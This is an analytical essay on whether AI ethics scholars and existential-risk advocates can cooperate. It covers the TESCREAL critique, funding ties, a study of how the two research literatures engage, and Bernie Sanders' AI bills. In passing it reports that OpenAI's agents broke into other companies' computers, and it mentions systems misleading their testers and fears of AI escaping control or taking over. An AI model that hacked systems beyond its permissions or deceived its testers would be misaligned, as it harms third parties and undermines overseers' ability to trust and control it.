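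This argument depends on how one reads "existential risk". Torres says the term essentially means anything that would prevent the posthuman utopia. Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk that could annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or drastically and permanently curtail its potential. His definition does not mention a utopia, though "potential" is vague enough to include one. Many people now use the term to mean only that everyone might die. Torres's description also fits the founders of AI safety better than the field today, where much of the published work is about problems such as noisy data.

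Even Yudkowsky, one of Torres's main targets, wants a short-term policy similar to the one Torres wants. Brennan notes that Yudkowsky would pause AI research indefinitely and that Torres favours a moratorium, perhaps a permanent one. But Yudkowsky still hopes for what he calls a "glorious transhumanist future" once someone knows how to build AI safely, and Torres does not want that future. They could support the same bill now and become opponents again if alignment were solved.

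Sharing Torres's goals does not make a partner safe. Fortune (2026) reports that both founders of Stop AI were previously involved in Pause AI and broke with it over tactics. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place because callers had told police that one of the founders was threatening to murder people at its offices. Stop AI describes itself as non-violent. Earlier that year Torres had predicted that effective altruists might start to talk about using force against AGI. A scholar who worries about violence therefore has to look at each group's conduct, whatever its philosophy.

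### Whether the label fits the people

Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine close to effective altruism, accepts that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying AI costs lives. Yet both assume that human minds aren't unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that humanity's descendants should spread through space. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about almost everything but share the premises of liberal democracy.

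Brennan objects that Torres infers what each person in a debate believes from the debate's premises. Someone can worry about advanced AI and give to effective altruist charities without wanting to become posthuman. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh's 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, similarly treats the label as a kind of conspiracy theory that lumps together people with incompatible politics. Hughes is hard to fit into Gebru and Torres's account because he has argued for years for a democratic, left-wing transhumanism with broad access to new technology.

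These replies work well against guilt by association, because a scholar choosing a partner needs to know what that person wants and can't learn it from an acronym. They work less well against the objection to the movement's funding, since a grant can tie a group to its donor even if nobody on the staff shares the donor's goals.

Brennan also disputes that the ideas have made anyone dangerous. Torres asks what would be off limits to people who believe that paradise is at stake. Brennan answers that effective altruists mostly refuse to follow their thought experiments to the end, that large funders such as Open Philanthropy support people alive today as well as future generations, and that the community universally condemned the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, its best-known donor. Jacobin has since reported that Manifund, an effective altruist fundraising body, hired Caroline Ellison, a former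 colleague of Bankman-Fried who had also been convicted of fraud. The hiring supports Jacobin's picture of an organisation that protects its own people, although the considerable uproar it caused supports Brennan's account of the members.

The eugenic history of the movement's ideas doesn't settle whether they are true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, and ethics researchers now use statistics to expose discrimination. Likewise, Bostrom's transhumanism isn't evidence for or against the claim that AI agents will escape their developers' control. Gebru and Torres have a better argument when they say that the old attitudes persist and lead companies to build harmful systems, but that argument requires evidence about the companies today.

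### Existential-risk advocates who attack the same ideas

Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement. In September 2026 he made an argument that sounds much like Torres's in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), which attacks total utilitarianism. This is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting every sentient being impartially. If AIs could feel, and could turn a watt of electricity into more pleasure than a person can, the theory would favour giving them the resources. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and the philosopher Carl Shulman consider a compromise that leaves humans 0.01% of everything. He also quotes Torres on longtermism.

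Hendrycks also complains about the movement's ties to industry. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of effective altruism's central organisations, now works at Anthropic, and people from the movement hold leading alignment posts at OpenAI and DeepMind. To show how common the dangerous views are, Hendrycks cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior. This is Critch's guess, not a survey result. But the safety researcher David Krueger has raised the same worry, telling Canadian members of parliament that some people in the industry want to see AI replace humanity, according to openparliament.ca.

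In November, Connor Williams went further in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026), arguing that the movement has become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead.

These essays remove part of the obstacle to an alliance by showing that not everyone who warns of extinction wants a posthuman future or defends effective altruism's place in the industry. An AI ethics scholar could work with Hendrycks or Williams on, for example, a rule requiring AI companies and the nonprofits that advise on them to disclose their financial ties.

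Hendrycks's essay would probably not satisfy Torres, because it is mainly about replacement by AIs and doesn't address much of what Torres opposes. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres argues that attacks on people who want AIs to inherit the world miss a larger group, who reject that idea but want to become posthuman themselves by merging with machines.

Hendrycks's remedies also raise difficulties for AI ethics scholars. He suggests that the government should one day block the influence of utilitarians inside AI companies. Scholars who remember how Google treated Gebru and Mitchell may not want officials to judge researchers by their moral philosophy. He also recommends "Eigenism", which weights concern for other people by how closely connected one is to them. An engineer in San Francisco who followed it could rank a poorly paid data worker in Kenya near the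 bottom, and AI ethics scholars have spent years trying to get such workers noticed. Hendrycks also has ties to a billionaire through his work advising Musk's company xAI, though TIME reports that he holds no equity and takes a salary of one dollar a year to avoid conflicts of interest.

Hostility to effective altruism is a poor test of whether someone is an ally of AI ethics scholars. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Trump administration also attacks the movement, for promoting AI "doom". Yet the administration's own safety standards for AI companies are voluntary.

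## The case for cooperation and what has happened in practice

Calls for the two fields to cooperate predate ChatGPT. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Cave worked at a Cambridge centre on the future of intelligence, and Ó hÉigeartaigh at a neighbouring one on existential risk. They thought it was a mistake to divide people into near-term and long-term camps because the two sets of problems were connected. Brauner and Chan made a similar case from the safety side in 2023, tracing both kinds of harm to shared causes.

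Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh saw the dispute as mainly about timing, which was a fair description in 2019. Since then, the leading critics have objected to the existential-risk movement's donors, ideas and closeness to industry. Learning that two problems share a cause may give a scholar a reason to support the same remedy, but it gives her no reason to trust the people who work on the other problem.

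### Whose terms, and whose numbers

Some ethics scholars would cooperate with safety researchers if the field changed. Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had led the White House science office, made this case in *AI safety on whose terms?* (*Science*, 2023). They observed that companies were spending heavily on safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from current products. They argued that a purely technical programme could not deal with present or future dangers, so safety research had to become "sociotechnical", studying the people and institutions around a system as well as its software. Ethics scholars would then help decide what counts as safe and which questions the field studies.

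The remedies that ethics and safety researchers propose overlap more than their quarrel suggests, partly because ethics researchers invented some of them. Gebru and colleagues designed "datasheets", which record where training data came from, and Mitchell and colleagues designed "model cards", which report how well a model works and for whom. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh match these with similar methods from safety research, such as risk assessments and the monitoring of AI supply chains. A regulator who can demand a company's records can search them for both discrimination and signs that a system misled its testers.

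Nathalie Maréchal, a technology policy researcher at Northeastern University, often hears this argument from progressive nonprofits in Washington. She told Bender and Hanna in May 2026 that colleagues want to "make common cause" with existential-risk advocates and teach them to care about racism and poverty, because they think the same policies would reduce both kinds of risk. Maréchal called that impossible because the existential risk is "made up". Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' computers. A rule requiring companies to log and report what their agents do would have helped the victims, regardless of what its supporters believed about extinction.

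The argument that an alliance would bring political strength comes mostly from the safety side. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them men and nearly all white. In polling by Seismic, every demographic group had ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. A pro-industry campaign network had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks the safety movement can't match that money unless it allies with people worried about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres.

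Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a movement campaigning on every AI issue would drop extinction. He also worries that popular demands such as data-centre moratoriums don't always make good law. His first worry mirrors the distraction critique, in that people on each side expect the other side's issue to displace their own. John Sherman, who runs a group that warns the public about extinction, is willing to take that risk, and told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

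An ethics scholar could take that as an admission that her life's work is secondary. The difference in priorities would matter most at the end of a negotiation, when legislators offer to keep one clause and drop another. A partner whose priority is extinction risk may then accept a bill without the clause on wages, so a scholar would want to agree on the alliance's terms beforehand.

### How often the two literatures engage

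Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how AI ethics and AI safety researchers treat each other in print. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those published since 2018 at the field's two main conferences. The 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

A language model then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. One measured engagement, meaning how directly the paper took up the other field's positions. The other measured integration, or how far it combined the concerns of both fields. Counting 3 or 4 as high, the scores sort the papers into four modes:

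- Disengagement is low on both.
- Compartmentalised coexistence is high on integration but low on engagement. The two sets of concerns appear side by side and nobody discusses the tension between them.
- Radical confrontation is high on engagement but low on integration, as when an ethics paper argues that fear of future catastrophe hides present harm.
- Critical bridging is high on both. Its authors work on a shared problem and state their disagreements openly.

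The model could not score 19 papers because their full text was not online. The ethics and safety counts below are calculated from the percentages Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give for each field.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | about 96% | about 95% | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | about 24 | about 48 | 72 |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 |
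| Radical confrontation | 26 | about 6 | 32 |

The 95.4% figure is easy to misread because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to take up the dispute, but their scores measure only silence. Three quarters of the ethics papers never refer to AI safety, and 60% of the safety papers never refer to AI ethics. Someone who writes about errors in a loan-scoring program has no particular reason to mention rogue machines, and the omission doesn't show whether she would sign a letter with people who fear them.

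Ethics researchers confront the other field more than four times as often as safety researchers do. But 26 papers in seven years is very few, and almost as many ethics papers bridge the two fields as confront the other one. "Radical" may also be too strong a word for some of the 26, since a polite criticism made within its author's own framework could get the same pair of scores.

The researchers checked 272 of the scores by hand, including all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes. Their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own answers, so the higher figures aren't fully independent. They checked only 100 of the papers classed as disengaged. If two per cent of all the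 papers in that class were misclassified, they would have missed about 67 engaged papers, which is a lot compared with the 163 they found.

Research that bridges the two fields often focuses on values. About 31% of the bridging papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged ones, and a typical question is whose values a training method should instil. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with protecting systems against attack, a standard topic in safety research.

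The most useful result for a possible coalition is about public oversight, a theme that includes auditing and incident reporting. It comes up in 13 of the 38 safety papers that bridge the fields and 7 of the 26 ethics papers that confront the safety field, but in only one of the 21 ethics papers that bridge them. This suggests that some scholars who reject the safety field's outlook want the same kind of law as the safety researchers who seek common ground, though the numbers are small and a language model coded the papers without a human check. A campaign that recruited only the friendliest ethics scholars might miss the ones most interested in its bill.

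Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that researchers should work together on shared problems, such as what a test of an AI system can prove. They leave open whether the communities can or should unite, since separate groups may notice different things and uniting them might weaken good regulation. They also leave out funding and lobbying, which they think may be the main causes of confrontation. Critics of industry money would probably start there, and might point out that Kasirzadeh has a post at Google DeepMind as well as at a university.

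### Bernie Sanders and the ethics scholars

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has tried to combine the two sets of concerns in one programme, to the dismay of several ethics scholars. He began in October 2025 with a committee report predicting that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom* (Muldowney, 2025), the response from Bender and Hanna's newsletter, supported the report's proposals for a 32-hour week, profit-sharing, a "robot tax" and a doubling of union membership, but objected to how Sanders's staff had reached their forecast. They had asked ChatGPT which jobs were at risk, interviewed no workers facing replacement, and relied on estimates from Amodei and Musk.

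By then Sanders was also warning in *The Guardian* that a superintelligent AI might take control of the planet from humans. In February 2026 he repeated the warning in the Senate and met Yudkowsky in Berkeley. Gambino reports in *Slow this thing down* that Sanders said at Stanford that Congress and the public had "not a clue" about the scale of what was coming.

Sanders and Yudkowsky both support a moratorium on building data centres. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer supposes that Sanders saw a chance for "an alliance of convenience". Of Sanders's proposals, the moratorium comes closest to a demand that he, Yudkowsky and AI ethics scholars could all support for their own reasons. Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, has called local campaigns against data centres "great", and Gebru told Duran that the centres aren't really necessary.

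Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, thinks such alliances have a hidden drawback. He argues that politicians who accept that AI is about to transform everything let the industry frame the debate and overlook the risk of a stock-market crash. His claim that language models are mere "bullshit machines" is hard to maintain now that AI has helped prove some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. But his financial warning doesn't depend on that claim, because companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres and could fail to repay even if AI does transform the economy, but a few years later than investors expect.

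In March Sanders released a video in which he interviewed Anthropic's Claude about privacy. Gebru agreed that privacy was "a real problem" but wrote that his job now seemed to be "lobbying for Anthropic". She was objecting to a senator questioning a chatbot as if it were a witness, which advertises the chatbot.

The sharpest exchange followed a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI" that Sanders hosted in late April with Max Tegmark, David Krueger and two Chinese researchers. Tegmark compared humanity's prospects to those of zoo animals, which are caged by a smarter species. Sanders wanted a pause and an international treaty like those on nuclear weapons. Bender and Hanna played clips of the panel on their podcast and criticized it with Maréchal.

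They didn't reject everything Sanders stood for. Maréchal had attended his press conference with leaders of the nurses', teachers', flight attendants' and car workers' unions, and praised it as "really on point". Hanna complained that on the panel he mentioned labour and data centres only in passing and spent most of the time on doom. All three thought the panellists shifted responsibility from the people who build and sell AI to an imagined machine. Bender also thought the nuclear comparison failed because nuclear treaties restrict what governments themselves do, whereas an AI treaty would have governments promise to control private companies. That difference is real, but it doesn't defeat the comparison, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges its members to police what private firms make.

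The panel was closer to the truth on some factual points. Krueger said that the leading companies were using AI to write almost all of their code. Hanna called this "bullshit", but AI does now write most of it. Her doubts about coding tests, which Bender shares, were more reasonable.

Gebru commented on Sanders again on 12 May. According to Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026), she wrote that calling AI either a god or a devil helps sell it.

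In September, after the OpenAI break-ins, Sanders went further and announced a bill for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, cosponsored by Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls him the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban. Some on the left defended his warnings. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips argued against dismissing the dangers as hype or treating whistleblowers as "tech bros", and wanted unions and government regulation to confront the dangers together.

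Little is on record about what ethics scholars think of the bill, but its two halves should look different to them. Bender had said on the podcast that superintelligence is "never gonna happen", and anyone who believes that would expect a permanent ban on it to have no effect. The pause, however, would stop companies from training larger models now. Bender and her *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors opposed the race to build such models in 2023 for reasons of their own, so they could consistently support the pause while thinking the ban pointless.

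### Joint letters and legislative campaigns

Letters have offered little common ground. Gebru told Duran that every few years "these men, and it's usually all men, write a letter", and she traced the habit back to a 2015 letter from the Future of Life Institute. Signing the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 requires less agreement than signing the pause letter did. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 130,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. The public buy-in condition resembles Lazar's question about whether any democratic majority wants godlike AI. But the statement does not mention data workers, discrimination or copyright.

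The institute changed its approach in 2026. Its next declaration came out of a meeting in New Orleans that January, and *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists labour unions, faith groups, progressive organisations and conservative media figures among those who issued it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) warns in its preamble of lost jobs, threats to privacy and "ever more power in unaccountable institutions". It also condemns a fringe that wants to alter or replace humanity. An ethics scholar could have raised most of these concerns, and the last is close to Torres's own complaint.

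One of the few direct reactions to this rebranding came on Bender and Hanna's podcast. When Hanna said with heavy irony that the movement was "pro-human", Maréchal corrected her: "Pro post-human." The joke is unfair to the text, because the preamble says the opposite. Maréchal had better grounds for being suspicious of the money. She said effective altruists were pouring it into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks, which made it easier for progressives in Washington to decide to ally with them against a shared enemy.

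The coalition's political breadth gives it weight in Congress, but it also keeps people like Maréchal out. In September, Sanders and Bannon both spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) presents as a sign of how AI is upending political alliances. Tegmark had been joking since the spring about a "Bernie to Bannon coalition", a phrase that made Hanna groan. An advocate who fears extinction above all can tolerate a partner's other politics. But Maréchal regards the Trump administration's treatment of immigrants and of democratic institutions as the emergency, and sharing a platform with one of the administration's best-known champions would damage the cause she cares about most.

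Ethics and safety groups have also taken the same side on legislation. In May 2025 Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute testified to a House subcommittee against a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Encode, a youth-led group that works with safety organisations, campaigned against the same proposal. The Senate removed it that July by 99 votes to 1. This doesn't show that the two groups coordinated, and they didn't need to, because each wanted states to remain free to pass the laws it cared about.

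Groups can join a defensive fight like that one more easily than they can agree on a new law. Safety groups including Encode co-sponsored California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. Hanna says that it "foreclosed" policy on discrimination, labour protection, copyright and data transparency before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. The evidence for this is mixed. Newsom signed a law on the transparency of training data that same month, but a bill against discrimination by automated decision systems had died in the legislature weeks before. SB 1047 may have taken attention that the discrimination bill needed, though business groups had also lobbied hard against that bill.

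Joint planning is easier to find in research. In 2024 Kasirzadeh and the technology lawyer Lilian Edwards joined Krueger, Bengio, Ó hÉigeartaigh and many others to write *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a long agenda of open problems. They had to agree on a list of questions, which is much easier than agreeing on a bill, a donor or a speaker.
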